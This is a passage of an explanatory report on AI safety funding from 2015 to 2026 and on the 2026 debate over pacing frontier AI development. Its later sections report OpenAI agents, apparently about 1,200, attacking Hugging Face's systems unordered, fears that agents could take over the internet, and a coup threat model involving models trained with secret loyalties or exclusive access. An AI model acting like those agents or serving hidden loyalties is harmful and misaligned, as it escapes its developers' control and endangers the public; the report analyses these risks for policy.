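The foundation reviewed the results halfway through the three years. Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) repeats FLI's count of 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grant recipients had organised or attended. These numbers measure activity rather than progress, since a paper may have little influence and a researcher can attend a workshop without learning much about safety.

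The foundation's judgements of the projects are more informative:

| Projects | Open Philanthropy's judgement |
|---|---|
| 4 | Particularly likely to help the field grow |
| 9 | Promising, and unlikely to have happened without the competition |
| 6 | On policy and strategy; some would probably have happened anyway |
| 8 | By people or groups in the effective altruism movement; somewhat likely to have happened anyway |
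| 2 | Teaching programmes that it later funded itself |

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most useful ways to spend money and time, and many of its members prioritize AI safety. If the groups don't overlap, they cover 29 of the 37 projects. Only 13 projects are in the two most favourable groups, so perhaps a third of the total clearly achieved what the foundation had hoped for.

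About eight projects would have fallen below the cut-off without the foundation's contribution. The foundation thought six of these had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. If the weakest winners usually did well, some proposals that just missed out probably deserved money too. But the sample is small, and the foundation relied on the projects' own first-year reports.

Daniel Dewey, who had helped run the competition for FLI and had by then joined Open Philanthropy, supplied many of these judgements. He had low confidence in them because nobody had examined the projects in depth. The review leaves most projects unnamed, which protects researchers' reputations but prevents outsiders from checking the assessments. It is more believable where it goes against the foundation's interests, as when it reports that the staff member most involved was not sure the grant had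 been worth his time.

The foundation had also become more worried about researchers who describe their existing work as safety research to win a grant. Such relabelling makes it harder to tell how much a programme has expanded the field. If ten teams each receive $100,000 and four of them continue what they were already doing, only $600,000 of the $1 million pays for new safety work.

### The 2018 round and the growth of funding

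FLI spent another $2 million of Musk's gift in 2018. *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* (Conn, 2018) lists ten grants, ranging from $78,289 to $276,000. This second round focused on AI with abilities as general as a person's, whereas the first had covered topics from self-driving cars to weapons. Allan Dafoe, then at Yale University, received one of the two largest grants, to study how governments and companies should manage advanced AI. His programme later became the Centre for the Governance of AI.

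The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the effective altruism movement, estimated that the whole field spent about $9 million in 2017. The first FLI round, spread over three years, came to about $2.4 million a year, roughly a quarter of that estimate. The careers charity 80,000 Hours and the philosopher Toby Ord produced later estimates. The figure for 2022 is the sum of grants from four funds: Open Philanthropy, the FTX Future Fund, Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund, and the Long-Term Future Fund.

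| Year | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $9 million | The whole field |
| 2019 | $40 million | Spending by effective altruists (80,000 Hours) |
| 2020 | $10–50 million | Work to reduce risks from AI (Ord) |
| 2022 | $117 million | Grants from the four funds |

The estimates cover different things, so they do not form a consistent series, but the growth is too large to be explained mainly by differing definitions. If the first and last figures are roughly right, spending grew about thirteenfold in five years.

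Much of the new money came from cryptocurrency and was unreliable. In 2021 MIRI received about $4 million from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, and $15.6 million from an anonymous cryptocurrency investor. Together, these two gifts were worth more than twice as much as all 37 of FLI's first grants. Buterin also gave FLI a much larger amount of cryptocurrency that year. The FTX Future Fund, funded by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, promised about $32 million to AI safety projects between February and August 2022. FTX went bankrupt that November, and many organisations had to return money they had recently received.

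Safety funding was also highly concentrated. Open Philanthropy provided about $73 million of the 2022 total, Tallinn's fund about $7 million and the Long-Term Future Fund about $5 million, so a researcher whom Open Philanthropy rejected had few other places to apply. The four funds' shares, including the FTX fund's, give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of about 4,700. Without the FTX fund, the index rises to about 7,500, several times the estimate for owners of AI chips. The index leaves out smaller donors, governments and companies, but it also understates the influence of Open Philanthropy, which supplied about 40 per cent of the Long-Term Future Fund's money that year.

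Companies also did some safety research themselves. In 2023 DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and a smaller start-up, Conjecture, probably had between 25 and 95 safety researchers in total. If each researcher cost about twice their salary, including computing and offices, the four companies spent around $32 million a year, with a plausible range of $19 million to $54 million. Company managers decided what these researchers worked on, so this spending didn't give outsiders any more independence.

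American public funding for AI safety came slowly. After the Puerto Rico letter, an NSF official contacted Russell, who persuaded the agency to include similar language in a call for proposals. The government's main AI safety programme, and the NSF's first large one, offered $10 million in 2023 and another $10 million in 2024, nearly ten years after FLI's first conference. Open Philanthropy, a private foundation, supplied $5 million of the total.

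### Did the field need researchers more than money?

80,000 Hours has argued that a lack of skilled people limited AI safety more than a lack of money did. Researchers need years of training, while donors can give large sums quickly. On this view, a small budget in 2015 was not a major problem, because few people could have used a larger one well.

The FLI competition gives this argument some support. Nearly 300 teams applied at short notice, which suggests that many people were willing to do the work, but Open Philanthropy found fewer excellent proposals than it had expected. FLI also waited three years before awarding another $2 million of the money it already had. If there had been $50 million worth of excellent projects in 2015, it would have been strange for FLI to hold back $4 million.

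But the number of capable researchers depends partly on earlier funding. Few academics will learn a new subject if nobody pays for it, and graduate students need a salary for several years. Reviewers in the first year of funding will therefore find few experienced applicants, however promising the field is. The small grants may have made this shortage worse by discouraging some of the strongest teams.

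Later admission rates suggest a third shortage, of experienced mentors. In the summer of 2023, SERI MATS, a training programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, received 460 applications and accepted about 60 people. The programme cost less than $1 million, which donors could easily have doubled. Many of the rejected applicants may have been unsuitable, but the programme also had a limited number of mentors.

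Money can't produce such mentors quickly. Someone who began a doctorate with one of the 2015 grants would have finished in about 2020 and might have been ready to supervise others a few years later. Larger grants in 2015 might have done little for research that year but eased the shortage of supervisors in 2023. Donors who withhold generous funding until a field has enough experienced researchers are likely to wait too long.

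## Who funds AI safety research in 2025 and 2026

AI safety researchers can now apply for far more money than they could in 2015, but most of it still comes from a few donors. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists the main funders outside the AI companies. Its figures add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, compared with $117 million from the four funds that led the field in 2022. Manifund appears in its own list because it runs a website where people propose projects and fund them in public.

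The amounts below are Manifund's estimates from 1 November 2026, in millions of dollars. The last column is its estimate of each funder's full-time staff working on AI safety.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | 75 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | 3 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | 18 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | 11 |
| Astralis Foundation | Not given | 100 | 12 |
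| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | 10 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | 2 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | 1 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | 2 |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 | 1 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Manifund | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Transformative AI Fund | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 | 140 |

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, still gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Longview advises wealthy donors on their giving. Lightcone Commons pools several donors' money and pays part-time evaluators to advise on it. The Transformative AI Fund replaced the Long-Term Future Fund in August 2026. The OpenAI Foundation is only partly an outside funder, because it controls OpenAI's commercial arm.

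### What the totals count

Coefficient Giving provides more than half of the 2026 total, so the way its grants are counted affects the total most. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the head of its AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking says it committed $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and supporting the organisations they work in), up from $168 million in 2024. Manifund arrives at $409 million for 2025 by adding $324 million from Coefficient's public list of AI grants to $85 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks. Using Coefficient's own figure would reduce the 2025 total to $508 million.

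A commitment can also cover several years of work. Coefficient recently recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may not be trustworthy. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Recipients will spend much of this money after 2026, so safety work is growing more slowly than commitments are.

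The figures for the OpenAI Foundation and Longview make up almost a quarter of the 2026 total, and both are uncertain. The foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million of grants for "AI resilience", and Manifund used that to estimate the foundation's total for the year. By November the foundation had not published a list of recipients. Longview's $200 million was a target in recruitment material that it has since taken down, though Longview still expected 2026 to be much bigger than 2025.

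Double counting is a smaller problem. Coefficient gave BlueDot $25.6 million over three years, and some of this is counted again when BlueDot awards its own grants. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund has paid out $2.8 million through Manifund this year, and up to $2.8 million of the old Long-Term Future Fund's money also appears under Lightcone Commons. Even if all of BlueDot's grants came from Coefficient, these overlaps would come to about $17 million, less than 1 per cent of the 2026 total. There may be other overlaps, since Longview's clients could give through another fund on the list.

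Much of the money doesn't pay for research. BlueDot offers people up to $200,000 to move into AI safety or biosecurity. Macroscopic's $100 million is the upper limit for all its interests, including animal welfare. According to the OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI*, its programme starts with engineered pandemics, cyber security, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. Only the third of these is AI safety research in the usual sense.

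The list leaves out governments and some companies, which lowers its total. For example, in October 2026 Nvidia promised British researchers computing resources that it valued at $250 million over five years, which would add $50 million a year.

### Comparing safety money with capital spending

Dividing the safety totals by the capital expenditure of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta gives

$0.566 billion / $410 billion ≈ 0.14 per cent

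for 2025, and

$1.852 billion / $725 billion ≈ 0.26 per cent

for 2026. The four firms therefore spent about $720 for each dollar of outside safety funding in 2025, and planned to spend about $390 in 2026. Safety funding grew faster than capital spending, although both figures for 2026 are partly forecasts.

The ratio is easy to misread because most of the firms' capital spending isn't for developing new models. The outside funders' total for all of 2026 would have covered about 17 days of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, though that spending also includes the cost of answering customers' queries.

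The safety total is also incomplete because it omits what AI developers spend on their own safety research. The estimate of $32 million for four companies in 2023 is too old to be useful. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that the company invests heavily in this work and announces a $7.5 million grant for outside researchers. The grant does not show how much OpenAI spends on its own research.

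A rough calculation shows how much the omission could matter. If the developers together employed 1,000 safety researchers and spent $1 million on each, including computing (both numbers are invented), the additional $1 billion would raise the 2026 ratio from 0.26 to 0.39 per cent. The developers would then control more than a third of safety spending, which would still be very small next to the four firms' investment.

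Neither ratio shows how much more money safety researchers could use well. For that, one has to look at what they buy.

### What the large grants buy

Coefficient's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new non-profit led by Geoffrey Irving, former chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The Future of Life Institute's first 37 grants, made in 2015, together totalled less than a twentieth of that amount. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs.

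Resolution wants to develop mathematical theory and careful experiments that would give people more confidence that an AI system will do what its developers intend. Mathematicians traditionally need little equipment, but Resolution plans to have AI models do part of the reasoning. The $160 million would help pay for the models' output and for chips to run small and medium-sized experiments. Resolution doesn't plan any large training runs.

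Staff are the other big expense. Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 people within two years. Assuming it employed 50 on average and the grant lasted three years, it would have about $1.07 million per person per year for salaries, computing and everything else. Its salaries are well above those of universities and most non-profits, but it says it can't match the shares that leading AI companies offer.

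BetaKit reports that Canada and Germany have given C$300 million, or about US$210 million at an exchange rate of 0.7, to the non-profit LawZero. That is roughly ten times what the American government's main AI safety programme offered in 2023 and 2024 combined. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, launched LawZero in June 2025 to build "Scientist AI", a system that would monitor other AI systems and restrain those that act on their own.

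LawZero will spend the money on researchers, an office in Berlin and its own computing in Canada, which two Canadian data-centre companies will help provide. With dedicated machines, it won't have to compete with OpenAI and Anthropic for rented chips. It chose to be a non-profit partly to protect itself from market and government pressure. Government money removes some of the market pressure but may add to the government pressure, although having two governments as funders gives it some protection if one withdraws its support.

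The Alignment Project, which UK AISI set up, spreads its money over many teams. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announces the first 60 grants and a total fund of £27 million, less than a quarter of Resolution's grant. If the first 60 projects used the entire fund, they would receive £450,000 each on average. Typical awards range from £50,000 to £1 million, according to BusinessToday's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, and some teams also get computing and expert advice.

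The Alignment Project supports work in fields such as economics, cryptography and cognitive science. Spreading small grants across fields is sensible because nobody knows which approach to alignment will work, and a theorist in one of these fields may need only a salary and a few colleagues. A group like Resolution can attempt things that sixty separate teams can't, such as quickly moving people and computing to whichever idea is doing best. Funding such a group also puts much more money behind its judgement.

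Nvidia's donation is computing time, so its value depends on the assumed price. At $5 per chip-hour, $50 million a year buys 10 million chip-hours, enough to run about 1,100 chips continuously. That is more than nine times the computing time of BLOOM's final training run, on much faster chips. It would support many experiments on existing models, but Nvidia decides where the machines go, and researchers can't use the donation to pay staff.

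### Money that depends on AI companies' shares

Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects the AI boom to create donors on a much larger scale, giving "$40-ish billion" a year. His estimate, from an interview in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), rests on a model by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who estimated that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new charitable assets. If donors gave away a tenth of these assets each year, that would be $37 billion.

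The $40 billion would go to all kinds of causes, from malaria to universities. If donors gave 5 per cent of it to AI safety, the field would receive about $2 billion a year, more than all the funders in the table together expected to give in 2026.

Only Anthropic has listed its shares so far. Інше ТВ's *ШІ-гіганта OpenAI оцінили у $1,25 трлн* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that OpenAI postponed its listing and cut a planned funding round from at least $30 billion to possibly $20 billion after AI companies' shares fell sharply. Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн* says the listing is now expected in 2027.

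Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny of leading AI systems is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". For example, a donor who holds $10 billion of AI shares and gives away a tenth of their value each year would donate $1 billion, but only $500 million if the shares lost half their value. AI companies might cut their own safety budgets in the same slump, so researchers could lose both sources of support at once. Many organisations lost funding in a similar way when FTX collapsed in 2022.

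Safety funding doesn't depend on AI shares to that extent yet, because Moskovitz's fortune began with Facebook and Jaan Tallinn's with Skype. But several of these older donors also have ties to AI companies. Tallinn led Anthropic's first major funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and Macroscopic (under an earlier name) also invested in it.

The OpenAI Foundation depends on a single AI company for almost all its wealth. At the end of 2025 it held $140.2 billion of OpenAI's equity and rights to further shares worth $26.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It gave away about $41 million that year, or 0.02 per cent of those holdings, mostly to community organisations.

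The OpenAI Foundation's giving has since increased. 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) reports that the foundation approved $1 billion of grants in eight months and has paid out several hundred million dollars. It has also pledged $25 billion for health and AI resilience, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba runs the resilience programme, and safety researchers cannot apply to it.

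A foundation in this position has a financial incentive to prefer research that makes OpenAI's products safer over campaigns for laws that would slow the company down. It will be hard to judge whether the foundation acts on this incentive until it publishes its safety grants. One useful test will be whether it funds people who have criticised OpenAI.

### Rules to keep funders independent

Besides giving grants, Coefficient invests in some for-profit companies working on AI or biosecurity, and it expects these investments to reach hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027. It doesn't want its work on AI policy to affect the value of anything it owns. In October 2026 it said that by default it and Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, will donate their shares in these companies to the Against Malaria Foundation rather than keep them.

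Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires staff who investigate grants to list relevant relatives, partners, close friends and former employers, and to update the list at least once a year. The legal team can ask for another reviewer or remove the employee from the investigation. Employees may not trade shares of companies on a restricted list. These rules address the kind of personal ties that GiveWell disclosed in 2015.

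They don't address the interests of future donors. Smith describes Coefficient as a favourite of Anthropic executives and expects it to be one of the main channels for their giving. Berger says it is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". But if Anthropic's employees supplied a large part of Coefficient's budget, a rule about its own shares would do little to reassure people who want stricter control of Anthropic.

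Astralis, which funds safety work mainly in Europe and Asia, has a stricter rule. It refuses money from major AI companies and their employees, from governments, and from political parties active in AI policy. It therefore can't accept any of the money that Anthropic's staff have gained from the company's listing, and it would have to turn down money from the two governments that support LawZero. Astralis has more than a dozen donors, none of them dominant.

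The Alignment Project takes money from Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, and from foundations. OpenAI's $7.5 million is about a fifth of the fund. OpenAI says its grant doesn't influence how UK AISI selects projects and only allows more of the approved ones to go ahead. Leaving the choice to a public body is a real safeguard, though the organisers might still hesitate to back a project that OpenAI strongly disliked if they could lose a fifth of the fund by doing so.

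Outside funding can make work like Redwood's possible. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood and one other outside organisation to analyse the attack. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, helped investigate it eight months after Coefficient had given Redwood $36 million.

Berger says Redwood would not exist without philanthropy. Its core funding came from elsewhere, so it could examine OpenAI's conduct without relying on the company to pay its staff. But OpenAI still chose whom to invite, and no donor could have forced it to give anyone access.

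### Is there still too little money?

Small projects offer the clearest evidence of a shortfall. In 2026 grantmaking.ai, a new programme that Manifund hosts, had $1 million to distribute and received 581 applications. Reviewers endorsed 91 of these, but the money covered only 33 grants, averaging $30,303. If all the winners were among the endorsed projects, another 58 went without. Funding them at the same average would have cost

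58 × $30,303 ≈ $1.76 million

By its reviewers' standard, the programme therefore had about 36 per cent of the money it needed, compared with about 83 per cent for the Future of Life Institute in 2015.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund also found more to support than it expected, recommending $63 million across 115 grants in its main 2026 round after estimating that it would distribute $14 million to $28 million. Some of the increase came from Moskovitz joining as a second donor, but Tallinn alone is paying $34 million, above the top of the estimate.

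The sums that small applicants lack are tiny compared with the field's total funding. At its August 2026 rate, Coefficient would commit $1.76 million in less than four hours. A larger total budget wouldn't necessarily reach these applicants, because a $30,000 proposal can take almost as long to review as a $3 million one. Even if one programme's reviewers endorse a project, other funders might not consider it good enough.

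Larger organisations seem to have less trouble raising money. FAR.AI, a research non-profit in Berkeley, raised over $30 million from several funders in 2025 and planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, 2026). Coefficient encourages established organisations to propose bigger budgets. It says it will still reject some good proposals, but that the main limit on its impact is staff time, not money.

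### Researchers, grantmakers and access to models

The funders in the table employ about 140 people on AI safety, so each would have to handle about $13 million in 2026. Many of them do administrative work rather than choose grants. The OpenAI Foundation had three publicly named staff for an expected $250 million. Coefficient has shortened its investigations to try to get more from its existing staff, and now usually requires only one person besides the lead investigator to approve a grant. It agreed to give $10 million for an institute under the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after their first conversation.

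Faster decisions ease the shortage of grantmakers but increase the risk of mistakes. A wrong decision wastes little on a $60,000 grant, but on a $160 million grant it could occupy dozens of the field's best researchers for years. Resolution went from its first conversation with Coefficient to a confirmed grant in only six weeks. The condition on the last $52 million provides some protection, but it concerns hiring and computing needs rather than the quality of the results.

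Experienced researchers are also scarce. Coefficient says the field has more promising projects than people to work on them. Rishub Jain, who worked on safety at Google DeepMind, asked Coefficient for a small grant to cover research expenses, and a programme officer encouraged him to return with a more ambitious plan. NDTV Profit reports that Jain's non-profit, Sampura Research, has since raised $6.5 million, with another $4.2 million pledged, to combine human and AI judgement in checking whether AI systems behave safely.

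Jain's case supports the idea that a shortage of people limits the field, since the funder wanted more from him than he had asked for. It also shows how money can help, because he had planned to work as an independent researcher until he realised how much support was available. BlueDot's career grants, which average about $59,000, are also meant to produce new researchers.

Higher salaries add less to the field when they only move people within it. Resolution's founders came mainly from UK AISI's alignment team and Timaeus, another safety research group. They may accomplish more together than before, but the British government has lost the people who ran its alignment fund. Berger says government safety institutes have struggled to keep staff. A donor who wants more safety research in total has to pay for training or draw people like Jain away from AI companies.

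Access to unreleased models is harder to buy. OpenAI's fellowship for outside safety researchers, which runs from September 2026 to February 2027, provides a salary, computing support and credits to use the company's models. The fellowship doesn't include access to OpenAI's internal systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026). Fellows can therefore test how a released model answers, but can't freely examine its parameters or watch a new model change during training.

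Even the OpenAI Foundation has to arrange access for its grantees, and it has advertised for someone to manage its relationship with the company and secure tokens and model access. Tallinn is trying a different approach, offering a prize of $5 million to $20 million for leading AI companies that begin inspecting each other's security under independent supervision. The prize might help a willing company justify the effort, but the money alone is unlikely to persuade a reluctant one, since Anthropic spent $5 million on compute and infrastructure about every 70 minutes in the third quarter.

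Much safety research doesn't need access to closed models. Open-weight models and Olmo are enough for many studies, and Resolution's mathematical work may depend even less on any particular model. But researchers do need that access to check a company's claims about its newest system or to investigate something the system has done. Only the developers can provide it, either voluntarily or because a law requires them to.

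### Too few funders, with too much in common

If each funder in the table counts as independent, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index for safety funding fell from about 5,400 in 2025 to 3,300 in 2026. Coefficient's share fell from 72 to 54 per cent, mainly because the OpenAI Foundation, Longview and Astralis expected to give much more. The 2026 index is still at least twice the estimate for owners of AI chips.

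The index understates how much of the funding depends on one couple, Moskovitz and Tuna. Moskovitz is paying for $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round and planned to put about $5 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons. Coefficient directed more than $1 billion to all causes in 2025, and Tuna told Stanford PACS, a university centre that studies philanthropy, that over $200 million of this came from other donors. If other donors supply the same share of Coefficient's AI safety funding in 2026, she and Moskovitz will provide around 45 per cent of all the money in the table.

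The funders' staff and advisers also overlap. The head of the Transformative AI Fund is an evaluator for Lightcone Commons. The founder of the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund advises Schmidt Sciences, and Schmidt Sciences' former head of AI safety now works at the OpenAI Foundation. An applicant rejected by one funder may well be judged by the same people, or by people with the same opinions, at the next.

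In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a grant recommendation it had already announced, because it found the recipient's public statements objectionable. The fund had good reason to care about whom it supports, and it explained the decision publicly. But when a few donors provide most of the money, researchers may become cautious about saying things those donors would dislike.

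AI safety funders disagree with one another. Tallinn supports efforts to restrict AI, including speed limits and off-switches, while the OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in a company that such limits would affect. Macroscopic is concerned about the welfare of AI systems, and Astralis funds cooperation with China. Shared evaluators can save applicants time, and a single large donor can support a risky idea that a committee would reject.

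Funding can come from more donors without becoming more independent. If hundreds of Anthropic employees began giving to AI safety, the index would fall, but more of the field's income would depend on Anthropic's share price. Governments can provide large sums without that dependence, and LawZero's grant is the largest in this section, but they can cancel a programme after an election. A safety group is probably best protected when it has money from a government, an older fortune and some AI wealth, and could survive losing any one of them.

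## Whether having few developers makes AI safer

Safety grants pay for research, but developers and governments decide how quickly more powerful AI arrives. In 2026 people at the leading companies began asking for ways to slow AI development. Their proposals assume that only a few companies can train the most powerful models, so the concentration that worries competition authorities might also help make AI safer.

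### The 2026 calls to slow down

The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* appeared on 28 July, signed by 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Willison later recorded 1,324 signatures, including those of Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories asked the American government to support international work on the technical and legal tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. They did not call for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes. They also made no promises on behalf of their employers.

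*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) gave two reasons for going further. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had shown how badly a company could lose control of its models. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents might be able to take over the entire internet.

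He proposed that each frontier developer first give outside evaluators roughly the access its own employees have. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from governments where the law prevented such agreements. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, while Elon Musk thought research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new abilities from the public. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to preserve an American monopoly.

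On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that monitoring, work with an outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge of getting problems fixed. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord is not a law and does not set up a common auditor or a single testing method. None of the four promises limits how fast a company develops AI.

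### What had followed by December

In October Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, company hardware, office space and access to its internal systems. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, apart from limited redactions, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi argues that the companies have still not provided fully employee-like access because they want to protect trade secrets.

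Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) set out five principles for legislation and described what Anthropic was already doing. The details below come mainly from Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

| Proposed law | Anthropic's practice |
|---|---|
| Risk assessments when a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally, as well as at release | Risk reports, several of which METR has reviewed |
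| Tests by a government agency or licensed body, with official power to block a model | Evaluators that Anthropic selects, who have no legal power to block a model |
| Outside evaluators inside every frontier developer | Six METR employees |
| A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help improve its successors | A trial wait of 14 days |
| Official power to stop training when safety lags behind capability | A delay of at least six weeks, to January, in starting to train its next model |

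During the waiting period, a company can still use the new model for safety work and older models for everything else. If it finishes a frontier model every 90 days, a 90-day wait would always keep its capabilities researchers one model behind, while a 14-day wait would keep them behind only 16 per cent of the time.

Anthropic presents its measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. The company released two new frontier models in November, the Bulgarian news site Actualno reported. It has since paused further general releases until it can detect misuse better, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The same article reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

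Nobody can enforce the letter or Amodei's principles, and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary. Some state laws, including California's SB 53, bind developers. But thezvi complains that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept a separate policy for its real decisions.

Export controls have had more immediate effects. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with them, and that the government made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. So the American government can hold back a model when it wants to. But export law deals with who may receive a technology, so it is poorly suited to controlling how quickly a company trains the next model.

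### The case for few developers

A government can inspect a handful of companies closely. If every developer needed a team of six evaluators, the size of METR's, five developers would need 30 evaluators and a hundred would need 600, in a field that already lacks experienced people. The work is also expensive. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation (Anthropic, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Together they would spend an average of at least $400 million a year, more than a fifth of what outside safety funders expected to give in 2026.

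A small group may also find it easier to agree to slow down. A company that slows alone risks losing customers and staff to its competitors, even if all of them would prefer a slower pace. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) takes its title from this problem. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) warns that commercial pressure could start a race to the bottom on safety, and argues that joint testing and shared information could reduce this risk. According to Lawfare, one leading developer has said it would expect to slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did so too.

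Suppose that each company independently has a 90 per cent chance of keeping a promise to slow down. The chance that they all keep it is

0.9^3 ≈ 73 per cent for three companies

0.9^10 ≈ 35 per cent for ten companies

Having few developers helps mainly because fewer companies have to reach an agreement and be checked for compliance. Without an agreement, three companies won't necessarily race less fiercely than ten. According to Amodei, leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Two evenly matched companies can put each other under great pressure.

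Fewer developers also means fewer places from which someone can steal a dangerous model and run it without the developer's monitoring. Good security is largely a fixed cost, so rich companies can afford it more easily. Anthropic now trains and runs its most sensitive models only on computing clusters with tightly restricted access, according to Mynavi News. It has also found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems, Diario TI reports. A small developer would struggle to pay for such a search, but finding so many problems also suggests that a wealthy company can be quite poorly protected before it searches for them.

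### The case against

When only a few companies can build the most powerful AI, their executives make decisions for everyone else. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial competition is dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself, especially when Amodei's own company is winning. Amodei agrees that self-regulation is not enough. In January, according to Quartz, he wrote that society might lack the maturity to handle the power it was about to receive.

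The gravest danger is that a small group could use AI to seize control of a country. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought examined this risk in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone attempting a coup today needs many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and they can refuse. AI systems that could do those people's work would remove this safeguard. The report describes three ways in which this could happen:

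- **Open loyalty.** A head of state or company replaces people with AI systems that obey only the leader.
- **Secret loyalty.** Someone inside a developer trains models to serve that person covertly. The army and government adopt these models, which may also pass the loyalty on to the models they help to build.
- **Exclusive access.** A small group controls AI that is far better than anyone else's at tasks such as strategy or cyber attacks, as the Omega Team does in Tegmark's story.

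Having more developers would help most against exclusive access, because other groups could resist with AI of similar strength. It would help less against a president who ordered loyal military systems from several suppliers. Davidson and his colleagues therefore also recommend checking models for secret loyalties and giving several independent bodies access to the strongest capabilities. Embedded evaluators, one of the proposals for supervising a small number of developers, could do some of that checking, which would also reduce the danger of concentration.

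The argument is about future systems, and no known coup has worked this way. The July attack on Hugging Face is only indirect evidence for it. Hundreds of agents cooperated on an attack that nobody had ordered, which shows that AI can coordinate on a large scale without human helpers, but the agents weren't serving anyone's political aims.

Roughly 95 per cent of the 1,200 or so agents involved in that attack ran the same OpenAI research model, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, so they probably shared most of their weaknesses. Likewise, if hospitals, banks and government offices all used one developer's model, a single fault could affect them all at once.

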